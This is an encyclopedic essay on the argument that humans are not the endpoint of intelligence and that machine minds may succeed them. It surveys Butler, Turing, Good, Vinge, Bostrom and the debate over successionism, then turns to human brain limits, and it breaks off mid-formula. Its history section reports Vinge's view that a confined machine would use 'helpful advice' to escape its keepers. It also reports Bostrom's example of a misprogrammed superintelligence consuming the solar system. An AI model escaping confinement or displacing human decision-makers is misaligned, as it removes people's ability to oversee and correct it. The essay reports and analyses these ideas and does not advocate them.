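# The argument that humans are not the endpoint of intelligence and that machine minds may succeed them

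## What is claimed, and who first claimed it

The idea that humans are not the endpoint of intelligence is discussed in transhumanist philosophy and the study of artificial intelligence. Its supporters argue that human intelligence is near the minimum a species needs to found a technological civilisation, that much higher levels are possible, and that machines may reach them and replace humanity. Samuel Butler published a version of the idea in a New Zealand newspaper in 1863. Physicists, mathematicians, roboticists and philosophers have since reworked it, disagreeing about what the successors would be and whether anyone should want them.

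### Terms

Transhumanism is the view that humans can and should use technology to go beyond their present biological limits. A transhumanist may want people to have longer lives or better memories without being interested in machine minds. The two subjects overlap because people who regard human limits as accidents of biology readily ask what a mind without those limits could do.

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many different domains, including unfamiliar ones. A program that can only play chess lacks it, however well it plays, because it can't go on to learn plumbing as a person could. A superintelligence is a mind that far exceeds the best humans in practically every intellectual activity, including scientific research and political strategy as well as calculation. This definition covers only performance and doesn't specify whether such a mind would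 be conscious or what it would want.

Succession means that machines replace humans as the beings that chiefly decide what happens on Earth. It would include both human extinction with machines left in charge and comfortable human lives under machine rule. If machines did every job better than people but people still decided what the machines worked on, that would not be succession.

### The six claims

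The argument consists of five claims about what is or will be the case, and one about value.

1. Humans sit near the minimum level of general intelligence at which a species can start a technological civilisation.
2. Intelligence far above the human level is physically possible. In other words there is a lot of headroom, meaning distance between the best human performance and the best performance that physics allows.
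3. Machines can have intelligence of that kind.
4. People will build such machines, or will build machines that go on to build them.
5. The machines will displace humans as the beings that chiefly decide what happens.
6. This would be good, or at least acceptable. The name for this view is successionism.

Claim 1 makes it plausible that minds could be more intelligent than humans, since a species only just intelligent enough for civilisation is unlikely also to be the most intelligent possible. It doesn't prove this, because some physical limit might lie just above the minimum needed for civilisation. Nor is the claim required, since much greater intelligence could be possible even if humans were far above that minimum.

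Claims 2 to 5 form a chain. Superintelligent machines can displace people only if someone builds them, and someone can build them only if they are possible. A person who gives each of these four claims a 90 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about 66 per cent.

No forecast can settle claim 6, because someone may think succession certain but dreadful, or desirable but unlikely. There are therefore three separate questions: whether greater intelligence is possible, whether to expect machine successors, and whether to welcome them. Writers often fail to separate them, for instance by treating the prospect of cleverer machines as a reason to make way for them.

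### Accepting some claims and rejecting others

The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle both reject the claim that machines can have minds like ours. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) conceded that if either of them is right, superhuman machines might never arrive. Penrose holds that human mathematical insight goes beyond anything a computer program can do, which would limit what machines achieve. Searle holds that a program manipulates symbols without understanding them. A machine could lack that kind of understanding and still outperform every human engineer and general, so Searle's argument does less than Penrose's to rule out succession.

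François Chollet, the software engineer who devised the ARC tests of machine reasoning, doubts that an intelligent machine could set off an intelligence explosion by designing ever better versions of itself, though he does not deny that machines can be intelligent. On his view, if machines overtook people at all, they would have to do so more slowly.

According to Vinge, Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, expected superhuman intelligences in the near future but did not accept that they would displace humans. Drexler regarded them as a threat, but thought that people could control them through rules or physical confinement and use their results safely. Vinge disagreed about both methods. He argued that a confined machine thinking a million times faster than its keepers would sooner or later give them "helpful advice" that also let it escape. He added that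 rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able than its unrestricted rivals, and competition would favour the rivals.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Richard Sutton offer the sharpest contrast over whether succession would be good, a question their predictions alone cannot settle. Yudkowsky is a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI. In an early statement of the institute's purpose, *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues took the possibility of runaway machine self-improvement seriously and aimed to lower the risk of catastrophe. Yudkowsky now expects succession if anyone builds superintelligence, and opposes it. He campaigns for governments to forbid building it, which would be pointless if he thought claim 4 beyond human control. Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement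 learning (the training of machines by reward), also expects succession, but accepts it as a further step in a long natural development.

### From Butler to Bostrom

Butler, the English novelist, was living in New Zealand when he wrote *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter published in The Press of Christchurch on 13 June 1863 under the name "Cellarius". He applied the reasoning of Darwin's *Origin of Species*, published in 1859, to machinery. He argued that people keep and improve the machines that serve them best, so usefulness to people takes the place of natural selection, and machines develop much faster than animals or plants. By giving machines more and more power to regulate themselves, he wrote, "we are ourselves creating our own successors". The machines in his account are designed by humans, not by other machines, and humans gradually become dependent on them.

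Butler expected humans to survive under the machines, as horses and dogs do under people. The machines would treat people well because they would need them for feeding, repair and reproduction. He also gave the machines better characters than ours, free of jealousy and avarice. Then he called for the immediate destruction of every machine, and added that if his readers found this impossible, their servitude had already begun. Parts of the letter are plainly a joke, such as when he looks forward to the courtship of steam engines. But Butler had the idea of succession nearly complete, including the point that it requires neither hostile machines nor human extinction, though he did not explain how a machine could think. *In New Zealand, the young Samuel Butler suggests the Darwinian rise* (Osborne) records that he later worked the material into his novel *Erewhon* (1872).

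J. D. Bernal, a British crystallographer, called normal man "an evolutionary dead end" and expected the successors to be altered humans. In *The World, the Flesh and the Devil* (Bernal 1929), he reasoned that a civilised worker lives mainly by mental activity, while the limbs take nine-tenths of the energy in the worker's food. He therefore proposed that, after 60 to 120 years of ordinary life, surgeons would move a person's brain into a rigid cylinder, supply it with blood from an artificial heart and lungs, and wire its nerves to whatever sense organs and mechanical limbs the work required. If surgeons could join a nerve to an electrical device, he argued, they could also join one brain to another. The resulting compound minds would outlive their members, because new brains would replace old ones while the shared memories remained.

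Bernal asked readers to take the surgical details as a fable, yet he gave the scheme, or something like it, about an even chance. Perhaps a tenth of the population, mostly scientists and technicians, would change, and the rest might live on in what he called "a human zoo", too well managed for its inhabitants to notice. He thought the split would be hindered because scientists share the loyalties of everyone else and science has to recruit its talent from the whole population, but he expected these forces to weaken with time. Bernal thus claimed that intelligence could rise above the human level and proposed a way to engineer it. He also allowed that the change could be described either as a new species leaving humanity behind or as humanity itself moving on, a difficulty that later writers also faced.

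Alan Turing (1951) applied the argument to computers in *Intelligent machinery, a heretical theory*, a lecture to the '51 Society at Manchester. He described how machines might learn and improve, and inferred that they would soon outstrip human powers. "At some stage therefore we should have to expect the machines to take control", he said, in a passage that Muehlhauser (2012) quotes in a timeline of early arguments in *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Turing referred his listeners to Butler's *Erewhon*, but he inferred machine rule from the machines' superior thinking rather than from human dependence on them, as Butler had. Most later versions of the argument follow Turing's reasoning.

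The word "transhumanism" became attached to these ideas indirectly. The biologist Julian Huxley proposed it in his 1957 essay *Transhumanism* as a name for the belief that the human species could transcend itself as a whole. The essay does not mention machine minds. Huxley thought that most people develop only a small fraction of their mental and spiritual potential, and he looked to education and a better social environment to release the rest. He described the goal as "man remaining man, but transcending himself", which is close to the opposite of succession. He did share the belief that there is room to advance beyond present humans, and thought that future life could differ from ours as much as ours differs from that of Peking man, an early human of the Stone Age. *Julian Huxley and Transhumanism*, a web page on the history of the term, traces the modern movement instead to Max More and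 his colleagues at the Extropy Institute.

I. J. Good, a mathematician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, gave the argument its most influential definition. Muehlhauser dates the start of Good's work on the idea to 1959. An early version in Good (1962) starts from a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. Good thought that engineers who had built such a machine could reach the level of a human baby at many times the expense, and the level of the baby Newton "and better" for a small percentage more. They could then educate the machine and ask it to design a larger and more economical one.

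Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one "that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, he inferred that such a machine would lead to an "intelligence explosion", meaning rapid, self-sustaining growth in machine intelligence. Good compared the machine with a single person, so a machine could meet his definition without matching all scientists working together. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people need make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. He nonetheless favoured building it, and opened the paper by saying that human survival depended on doing so early. He thought it more probable than not that someone would succeed within the twentieth century, but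 nobody did.

The roboticist Hans Moravec turned succession into something to look forward to. In *Mind Children*, Moravec (1988) started from the fact that humans inherit both genes and the culture they store in brains, libraries and computers. Culture still needs living people to maintain it. Moravec argued that once machines can maintain, reproduce and improve themselves, culture can pass from one generation of machines to the next without people, and humanity will find itself "usurped by its own artificial progeny". His evidence that this was coming was extrapolation. In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, he put the machines of 1900 on a level with bacteria and those of the late twentieth century on a level with insects. *Mind Children* forecast humanlike performance on a ten-thousand-dollar personal computer in forty years, or about 2028. Moravec (1998) recalled in the preface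 to a later book that he had earlier predicted human competence in twenty years on machines costing millions.

Moravec accepted that robots could displace people "from existence", and rather quickly. In a preview of his later book, he explained that this alarmed him less than it did others because he thought of the machines as children, built in humanity's image. His case for claim 6 there rests mostly on this metaphor, which a critic can reject without disputing any of his forecasts. The metaphor is still in use. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?*, Spinney (2026) reports that the host of a Silicon Valley dinner congratulated his guests, all AI workers, on being the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically. The story is second-hand, from a researcher who was there, and the host was referring to uploading human minds, not to robots replacing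 people.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, called the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence the Singularity, meaning a point past which existing models of the future stop working. He first used the idea in print in 1983, according to his bibliography, and set it out fully at a NASA-sponsored symposium in 1993. There he named four routes: intelligent computers, computer networks that "wake up", close links between people and computers, and biological improvement of the brain. He thought that having several routes made the outcome more likely, because the failure of one would not stop the others. He said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030.

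Vinge also argued for claim 4, saying that each advance in automation brings such economic and military advantage that banning it only ensures someone else makes it first. He thought Good had stopped short of the worst consequences, since the kind of machine Good described would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. Vinge regarded human extinction as one possible result. He distinguished "weakly superhuman" minds, which only run faster than ours, from minds of a better kind, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's thinking would produce one human insight.

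The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the subject a branch of risk analysis. Bostrom (2002), in *Existential Risks*, defined an existential risk as one that threatens to annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. In one of his examples, people ask a badly programmed superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the solar system into a calculating device to do so, killing the person who asked. A wrong goal is enough to make such a machine dangerous, even without ill will. But Bostrom was writing as a transhumanist, and he also counted it as an existential disaster if humanity survived but never became posthuman, meaning a society of greatly enhanced beings. His definition also leaves room for dispute over claim 6. Flourishing machine successors would be intelligent life that originated on Earth, so their replacement of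 humans is not obviously a disaster under the definition's wording, although the paper elsewhere describes existential risks as those that imperil humankind as a whole.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the scattered arguments together, with separate discussions of the routes to a superintelligence, how quickly it might arrive, its likely motives and how to control it. Bostrom also suggests in the book that humans are probably the stupidest possible species capable of starting a technological civilisation, which is the best-known statement of claim 1. The passages from Butler, Turing and Good do not rely on that claim.

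## Are humans only just intelligent enough for civilisation?

Claim 1 rests on an argument about timing. Bostrom described humans as probably "the stupidest possible biological species capable of starting a technological civilization", and said they filled that role "because we got there first", not because they are especially well suited to it. People who discussed AI online were drawing the same conclusion by 2010. They reasoned that the smartest humans became able to transform the world only very recently by evolutionary standards, so humans should be about as stupid as such a species can be.

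### The timing argument

The argument has four steps.

1. A species needs some minimum level of general intelligence to start a technological civilisation. This level is called minimal general intelligence.
2. Our ancestors began below the minimum and rose towards it by genetic evolution, which is slow.
3. Once a species passes the minimum, culture takes over. People can invent a technique, copy it and teach it within one lifetime, so a civilisation appears within a few thousand years.
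4. Evolution cannot carry the species much further in so short a time. The first people to build a civilisation are therefore only slightly above the minimum, and so are descendants who live soon afterwards.

The argument also rests on an unstated premise that intelligence was the last thing missing. In *Superintelligence*, a short essay with the same title as his later book, Bostrom (2009) came close to stating it when he called human brain power arguably the "chief rate-limiting factor" in the development of civilisation. If something else held civilisation back, intelligence could have kept rising past the minimum before civilisation began. A growing child who opens a garden gate on the first day she can reach the latch is only just tall enough. But if the gate was padlocked for years, her height on the day it opens is poor evidence of the latch's height.

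Suppose, as an invented example, that the average genetic potential for intelligence rises steadily by 0.01 standard deviations every 1,000 years. (A standard deviation measures how much people differ, and equals 15 points on most IQ scales.) The overshoot, the amount by which today's average exceeds the minimum, is then this rate multiplied by the time since the average crossed the minimum.

| Years since the crossing | What the date corresponds to | Overshoot in standard deviations | Share of people at the crossing whom today's average person would surpass |
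|---|---|---|---|
| 12,000 | Roughly the start of farming | 0.12 | 55% |
| 40,000 | Modern behaviour well established | 0.4 | 66% |
| 130,000 | Start of the previous warm period | 1.3 | 90% |
| 300,000 | Oldest known *Homo sapiens* | 3 | 99.9% |

Whether humans are only just intelligent enough for civilisation depends on the date of the crossing and on the rate. Humans are barely above the minimum if the most recent date is right. If the oldest is right, a person of average intelligence today would have been rare among the people who first crossed it, and "only just intelligent enough" would be a poor description of us. A rate ten times as high would give an overshoot of 1.2 even for the most recent date.

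### Why did nobody farm earlier?

Intelligence leaves no remains, so nobody can directly date when humans became intelligent enough for civilisation. Archaeologists can instead date the start of farming, which fed the first cities, and ask whether it began when people became intelligent enough or when some other obstacle disappeared.

Douglas Reay took this approach in *How minimal is our intelligence?* (2012), an essay on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI. He was responding to the writer Gwern, who had suggested that we should expect to find civilisation's problems hard, because a species that found them easy would probably have built a civilisation sooner. Reay looked at what a village needed in order to grow into a city such as Ur, in what is now southern Iraq. Above all, it needed food that people could store through bad years, which in practice meant grain. The Fertile Crescent,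 the arc of Near Eastern farmland that includes Ur, had a wider variety of grains than anywhere else and a long dry season that suited them. Storage improved gradually, from crude stone pits in about 9500 BCE to buildings that could preserve 80 tons of wheat for four years by 6000 BCE. In Reay's account, this development began when the climate stabilised about 12,000 years ago, after the last glacial period, which had lasted roughly 100,000 years.

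But an earlier warm period lasted from about 130,000 to 110,000 years ago, and nobody built cities then. People may not yet have been intelligent enough, which would suit the timing argument, but Reay preferred an explanation based on diet. The brain needs a fatty acid called DHA to develop, and he wrote that early humans got theirs from fish in the lakes and rivers of central Africa. About 80,000 years ago, a new gene let people make DHA from other foods, so they could leave the wet regions and reach the Fertile Crescent. He concluded that people of 100,000 years ago would not have developed civilisation much sooner even if they had carried every intelligence-related gene variant found today.

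The DHA explanation is weak. According to *Did Our Species Evolve in Subdivided Populations across Africa*, the oldest recognised fossils of our species come from Jebel Irhoud in North Africa, and other fossils more than 150,000 years old come from South Africa and Ethiopia. So people were living far from central Africa long before the date Reay gives for the gene. They also did not have to reach the Fertile Crescent to start farming, since people south of the Sahara later developed it independently. But the missed interglacial still does not prove a lack of intelligence, because, as Reay argues more generally, something else may have been missing.

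The many independent origins of farming are better evidence that people had the ability long before they used it. Richerson, Boyd and Bettinger (2001), in *Was Agriculture Impossible during the Pleistocene but Mandatory during the Holocene?*, counted about ten, including the Near East, northern China, central Mexico and the Andes. All fall in the Holocene, the mild period that began about 11,600 years ago. The crops show that these were separate inventions. In eastern North America, people were growing sunflowers, marsh elder and a local squash some 4,000 years before maize reached them from Mexico. All these populations probably inherited the ability from common ancestors who lived tens of thousands of years earlier, and a worldwide change then allowed them to use it. It would be a strange coincidence if they had each evolved it separately within a few thousand years of each other, when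 some of them lived an ocean apart.

Richerson and colleagues argued that this change was in the climate. Ice cores from Greenland show that temperatures in the last glacial period swung sharply over centuries and even decades. Off the coast of California, water temperature swung by about 8°C, compared with about 2°C in the Holocene. Low carbon dioxide limited plant growth, with about 190 parts per million in the air compared with 250 at the start of the Holocene, and large areas were very dry. Even today, weather destroys perhaps a tenth of a country's crops. If glacial swings in farming latitudes exceeded today's by as much as they did in Greenland, farmers would have suffered crippling losses in more years than not. People could not have adapted gradually either, because it takes thousands of years to develop crops, a balanced plant-based diet and new customs of work, and the climate kept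 changing faster than that.

The Natufians, who lived at the eastern end of the Mediterranean, provide a partial test. During a warm spell that began about 14,500 years ago, they settled in villages and gathered wild wheat and barley. When a cold and erratic climate returned for more than a thousand years, they went back to mobile hunting and gathering. After the cold period ended, their successors domesticated the same plants. Changes in intelligence are unlikely to explain this sequence, which closely followed changes in the climate.

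Some archaeologists have instead proposed that people took up farming only when their numbers had slowly grown too large for hunting and gathering. Richerson and colleagues tested this with the logistic equation, a standard model in which growth slows as a population approaches the largest number the land can support. If z is the population as a fraction of that number, z₀ is its starting value and r is the maximum yearly growth rate, the time needed to reach z is

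t = (1/r) × [ln(z/(1 − z)) − ln(z₀/(1 − z₀))].

A population growing at 1 per cent a year rises from 1 per cent of the limit to 99 per cent in about 920 years. Slow population growth therefore cannot explain why behaviourally modern people went some 30,000 years without farming. Slow cultural change cannot explain it either, since people in the Near East went from ordinary foraging to farming villages in about 4,000 years. These figures support step 3, that culture changes fast, but they count against the unstated premise that intelligence was the last thing missing. They suggest that people reached the minimum intelligence for civilisation at least 40,000 years ago, which rules out the most recent date in the table.

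Richerson and colleagues, however, are closer to the timing argument than to Reay on the missed interglacial. They noted that archaeologists have found no sign of farming technology from that time, and thought people then very likely lacked both the mental and the cultural capacity to develop farming. If so, the crossing happened between about 130,000 and 40,000 years ago. But they inferred this from archaic behaviour, and people with modern minds but less inherited knowledge might have left similar remains. The climate may again have been a barrier to farming. Antarctic ice suggests that earlier interglacials had a short peak of warmth instead of a long stable plateau, although other records show a stable climate from about 127,000 to 117,000 years ago.

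In *Institutional Evolution in the Holocene*, Richerson and Boyd proposed that the capacity for cumulative culture, knowledge that each generation inherits and adds to, evolved over the past several hundred thousand years. People who credit human success to culture more than to individual intelligence might argue that this capacity was what civilisation required. If so, the crossing could have come even earlier, well before the last interglacial.

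Defenders of claim 1 can reply that even 130,000 years is short, since it is less than 2 per cent of the roughly 7 million years since the human and chimpanzee lines separated. This reply is reasonable if "only just" means close compared with the gap between apes and people. It is less persuasive if the comparison is with the differences among people, because the overshoot of 1.3 standard deviations in the invented example would be about 20 IQ points. Bostrom's sentence does not make clear which comparison he meant.

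### What skulls and ancient DNA can show

Fossil skulls show the size of a brain much better than its abilities. The only direct evidence is the endocast, a cast of the inside of the braincase. According to *Evolution, development, and plasticity of the human brain*, endocasts give reliable estimates of volume, but the finer folds are hard to make out because layers of tissue separate the brain from the bone. The people of Jebel Irhoud had brains within today's range of sizes, but their braincases were longer and less round than ours. Brain shape therefore changed within our species, and brain function may have changed too. Size is an unreliable guide to ability in any case. *Endocranial volumes and human evolution* puts the average for 25 adult Neanderthals at 1,415 millilitres, at least as large as the average today, yet Neanderthals left no farms or cities.

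Ancient DNA is more informative about ability but covers less time. Geneticists use it to calculate a polygenic score, which adds up a person's gene variants, each weighted by its association with a trait in people today. Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026), in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, studied 15,836 people who lived in Europe and the Near East over the past 18,000 years. They found that the average polygenic score for performance on intelligence tests rose by 0.74 standard deviations per 10,000 years, mostly before about 2,000 years ago.

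That is over seven times the rate in the invented example, but it measures change in the score, and a standard deviation of the score predicts much less than a standard deviation of intelligence. In *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies*, a score of this kind explained only about 5.2 per cent of the variation in intelligence, which implies a correlation of about 0.23. A rise of 0.74 standard deviations in the score therefore predicts a rise of about 0.17 standard deviations in intelligence. The real genetic change could be larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variation, or it could be zero, if the variants had different effects in ancient conditions.

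Akbari and colleagues gave reasons for caution. Test scores and schooling mean nothing in a society without writing, so natural selection must have favoured something else that the same variants affect. Many of the variants that raise the score also go with a lower risk of type 2 diabetes, so the benefit may have had little to do with thinking. Brain volume showed no such trend, and in Iceland the score for years of schooling fell over the last century. However, the rise in the schooling score also appeared when the researchers used gene effects measured in East Asians, which makes it less likely that they had merely detected migration. Migration can easily mislead such studies. For example, *The selection landscape and genetic legacy of ancient Eurasians* attributes the height difference between northern and southern Europeans to steppe ancestry, not selection.

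Farming may even have helped cause such a rise. Reay suggested that some gene variants increase intelligence but require more energy, so they would spread once food became plentiful. The timing fits, but the skeletons of early European farmers show signs of poor nutrition, which counts against the idea that they had energy to spare.

The timing argument depends most on whether intelligence rose just before farming began. *Evolutionary Trajectories of Complex Traits in European Populations of Modern Humans* reports that the scores related to cognition were flat or slightly falling from the Early Upper Palaeolithic, which began over 40,000 years ago, until the Neolithic, when farming arrived. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* reports that a score for general cognition rose over roughly the past 20,000 years, while a score for variants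 linked to language stayed level. Neither result settles the question, because most Europeans adopted farming from the Near East, so their ancestors' scores are weak evidence about the people who invented it, and none of the samples is nearly as old as the last interglacial.

### Minimal for civilisation and minimal for generality

Being only just intelligent enough to start a civilisation is different from being only just generally intelligent. The online discussion of 2010 treated the two as the same by describing humans as on the cusp of general intelligence. But the hunter-gatherers of the last glacial period had long been generally intelligent. They spread into very different habitats, coped with violent changes of climate and invented tools such as the spear-thrower, all without farms or cities. If the climate explanation is right, humans were well past the minimum for general intelligence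 tens of thousands of years before they started a civilisation.

The minimum intelligence needed for civilisation also depends on things outside any single mind. A brilliant species might never build a city if its members lived alone or had no plants worth storing. It also matters whether the average person must reach the minimum or only a few inventors. If intelligence follows a bell curve, about one person in 740 is more than three standard deviations above average. That gives about 14 such people in a population of 10,000 and nearly 7,000 in one of five million. If civilisation depends on having enough of them, population growth could supply them without any genetic change.

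The date also depends on what counts as civilisation. Farming is more than 11,000 years old, but industry is less than 300. People in ancient Rome or medieval China were presumably about as capable as those who later built steam engines, so climate need not be the reason for a long delay between having an ability and using it.

### Why the minimum does not reveal the maximum

Even if the timing argument is sound, it doesn't show how much more intelligent than humans a mind could be, because it concerns only how close human intelligence is to the minimum needed for civilisation. Similarly, if the first aeroplane to cross a sea had barely enough fuel for the trip, its designers could not have concluded from this that a later one would fly twice as far. They would have had to study engines and fuel to find that out.

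Inferring from claim 1 that humans are far from the smartest possible species requires assuming that possible intelligence spans a wide range and that the minimum for civilisation could fall anywhere in it. It would then be a coincidence if the maximum lay just above that minimum. The assumption is plausible but open to challenge. Only one species on Earth has started a technological civilisation, perhaps because the minimum is close to the most that any animal brain can achieve. That humans reached it does not show that it was easy to reach, because only a species that had reached it could ask the question.

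Finding out how far intelligence could exceed the human level requires asking what prevents human brains from working better than they do. Knowing when humans became intelligent enough for civilisation isn't enough.

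## What limits the human brain, and which limits a machine escapes

Seven things limit the human brain: the energy it needs, the size of head a woman can give birth to, the space its wiring fills, the speed of nerve signals, the noise in thin nerve fibres, the length of a human life, and the lack of any way to copy what a person has learned. Evolution could probably have relaxed some of these limits, but others follow from the way nerve cells work and would remain however long evolution continued.

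### Energy and birth

The brain makes up about 2 per cent of an adult's weight but uses about 20 per cent of the energy the body spends at rest. In newborns its share is 60 per cent or more. Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature* that this was a heavy burden when food was often scarce. Most estimates put the brain's power use at only about 10 to 20 watts, and people in rich countries could easily eat enough to supply more.

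A bigger brain would also give off more heat. *Biological limits to information processing in the human brain* (Cochrane, Winter and Hardwick, 1995) calculates how large a brain could grow before the blood vessels that cool it took up too much room. Vessels fill about a fourteenth of the human brain, and the fraction doubles each time the brain's radius doubles. After three doublings they would fill just over half of it, but by then the brain would have 512 times its present volume. If cooling were the only limit, a brain could therefore be hundreds of times larger than ours.

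Birth is a more familiar obstacle to larger brains. A baby's head has to pass through a pelvis shaped for upright walking, but the human brain at birth is only about 30 per cent of its adult size. Hofman (2014), in *Evolution of the human brain*, argues that adult brains could become larger still without a radical change in growth before birth. A longer childhood would have been dangerous for our ancestors but is much safer now, and a caesarean section avoids the birth canal altogether.

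### Wiring

The tighter limits are inside the brain. Each nerve cell, or neuron, sends signals along a fibre called an axon. Grey matter contains the cell bodies and their local connections, while white matter consists mainly of long axons with a coating of myelin, a fatty insulation that speeds up signals. Hofman compared the two in monkeys, apes and humans and found that they grow at different rates as the volume of the whole brain, V, increases:

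grey matter ∝ V^0.985

white matter ∝ V^1.241

If the brain doubles in volume, grey matter roughly doubles too, but white matter grows by a factor of about 2.4. White matter makes up 9 per cent of the brain in pygmy marmosets and about 35 per cent in humans. If the trend continued, it would make up about half of a 3,000-cubic-centimetre brain.

White matter grows faster because the number of possible connections rises much faster than the number of neurons. If every neuron had its own line to every other, ten neurons would need 90 lines and a hundred would need 9,900. Brains reduce the wiring they need by grouping neurons into modules with few long connections between them, and by folding the cortex, the brain's outer layer, to shorten the distances. As brains grow, each neuron communicates directly with a smaller share of the others.

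Hofman found his upper limit by extending these curves. As a brain gets larger, the cortex and its wiring take up a growing share of it. The space left for other structures, such as the cerebellum and brainstem, peaks at 366 cubic centimetres when the whole brain is about 3,575 cubic centimetres, then shrinks. At about 8,750 cubic centimetres, no space would be left for them. Hofman treats a volume of about 3,500 cubic centimetres, where that space peaks, as the point of greatest processing capacity. This is two to three times the present human brain volume, and he puts modern humans at about two-thirds of the maximum capacity.

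These figures depend on a large assumption, because the model predicts only volumes and Hofman infers a decline in processing from a decline in the space for structures outside the cortex. He also extrapolates far beyond any living primate. He acknowledges that new structures or more specialised regions might change the result, though he sees no gradual path to a better brain within the existing body plan. If he is right, the best brain of this design would have about one and a half times our capacity.

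### Speed and noise

Long connections also delay signals. According to Cochrane and colleagues, signals travel at about 1 metre per second in the axons of grey matter and about 10 metres per second in the small myelinated axons of white matter. Thicker axons carry signals faster, but they take up space and push neurons further apart. Doubling an axon's width doubles its energy use but raises signal speed by only about 40 per cent.

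Cochrane and colleagues compared this travel time with the time signals spend crossing synapses, the junctions between neurons. If a brain has M synapses and each element connects to I others, a signal needs about log M / log I steps to reach any part of it. More connections mean fewer steps, but they also mean more wiring, a larger brain and longer journeys. With 10¹⁵ synapses and a signal speed of 10 metres per second, they obtained these results:

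| Connections per element | Steps | Brain diameter | Time at synapses | Travel time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50 | 1.25 cm | 100 ms | 1 ms |
| 10,000 (human brain) | 4 | 10 cm | 10 ms | 10 ms |
| 10¹⁵ (every element to every other) | 1 | 100 m | 2 ms | 10,000 ms |

The human arrangement has by far the shortest total time of the three. Varying connections and axon speed together produced a broad plateau, with the human brain 20 to 30 per cent below the best design, which has about twice the brain's volume. The paper nevertheless concludes that the brain is "within 10 - 20%" of its absolute maximum, and does not explain the difference.

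Neither percentage deserves much weight. Cochrane and colleagues define intelligence as how fast a system compares its situation with stored memories, and they leave out any gain from cleverer methods. They also assume that white matter fills about 90 per cent of the brain, far above Hofman's 35 per cent. The trade-off between connections and distance doesn't depend on these choices, and it explains why extra size alone would add little intelligence.

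Evolution could not instead have made neurons ever smaller and packed them more closely, because very thin axons send false signals. *The Limits of Intelligence* (2011), a survey of the research by the science writer Douglas Fox in Scientific American, explains the problem. Neurons produce electrical pulses by opening valves called ion channels, which heat can open at random. A thick axon has so many channels that one accidental opening makes no difference. Simon Laughlin, a neuroscientist at Cambridge, and his colleagues calculated that an axon 150 to 200 nanometres wide has so few that a single accidental opening can set off a false signal. The thinnest axons in the brain probably send about six false signals a second, and slightly thinner ones would send more than 100.

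Laughlin expected diminishing returns from putting more resources into the brain, not a fixed ceiling like the speed of light. In a LessWrong discussion of Fox's article, one reader asked why the same reasons would not apply to a chimpanzee. The question is fair, since axons were just as noisy and wiring just as bulky before human brains evolved. Physical trade-offs can show that improving a brain takes a lot of resources. Showing that little improvement is left requires a quantitative model, and the available models are crude.

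### Lifespan and copying

A person has only one lifetime to learn. In the LessWrong essay *Brain Efficiency*, Jacob Cannell estimates that someone who took in five words a second for 64 years would take in about 10 billion words. GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020, was trained on more than ten times as many. People learn much more from each word, which is why they can become experts at all, but they still need years to master one field and don't have time to master most others.

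Sotala (2012), in *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*, notes that people take two to three decades to become productive workers, and that raising a child in the United States cost over $200,000 even before university. Death then destroys most of what a person knows. Teachers and books pass on some knowledge, but a surgeon cannot put her skill directly into a trainee's brain, so each generation has to learn it again.

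A digital mind could be copied as a file, along with its skills. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses store about 10¹⁵ bits. If a digital mind needed that much storage, a connection carrying 100 billion bits a second could transmit a complete copy in under three hours.

### Why limits on neurons can support the transhumanist case

Even if human brains are close to their maximum, claim 2, that much greater intelligence is possible, can still be true unless every mind has to be made of neurons. If evolution stopped near the human level because axons are slow, bulky and noisy, that level reflects the limits of axons rather than of intelligence in general. Similarly, muscle and feathers set the top speed of birds, so aircraft engineers do not treat that speed as a limit for aircraft.

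Cochrane and colleagues thought that drugs and genetic engineering could at best bring people up to the brain's biological limits, while computers would keep improving, and suggested that humanity might already have a new competitor. The biological limits therefore weaken the case for enhanced humans, such as the surgically altered scientists in Bernal's essay, more than the case for machines. They may even make succession by machines more likely, because people could not easily keep up by improving themselves.

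The argument that machines can escape the brain's limits works only for limits specific to neurons. Computers also need wiring, give off heat and become less reliable as their parts shrink. According to Fox's survey, a transistor can become so small that one stray atom changes its behaviour. Engineers can respond by adopting a new technology, whereas evolution has to modify the parts it already has. Some limits might also come from the problems themselves, and a change of material would not remove those.

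### What digital hardware offers

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* and Sotala's paper both list advantages that a mind running on a computer could have over people. Most of these advantages correspond to one of the biological limits.

| Advantage | People | Digital minds |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, and axons carry signals at up to 120 metres per second | Processors run at about 2 billion cycles a second, and signals can approach the speed of light |
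| Size | The brain has to fit in a skull | The hardware can fill a building |
| Memory | Working memory holds four or five items | Working memory can grow with the hardware |
| Copying | Each new worker needs decades of upbringing and training | A new worker needs a computer and a copy of a file |
| Editability | Education and drugs change the brain only indirectly | Designers can alter the program and test the result |
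| Shared learning | People pass on knowledge slowly, through language and practice | One copy can transfer what it has learned to others |

The figures for speed are easy to misread. A processor that runs ten million times faster than a neuron does not make a mind that thinks ten million times faster, because billions of neurons work at once and a computer may need many operations to match one of them. More processors help only with work that they can share. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which says that if a fraction f of a task can run in parallel, n processors speed it up by a factor of

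1 / ((1 − f) + f/n).

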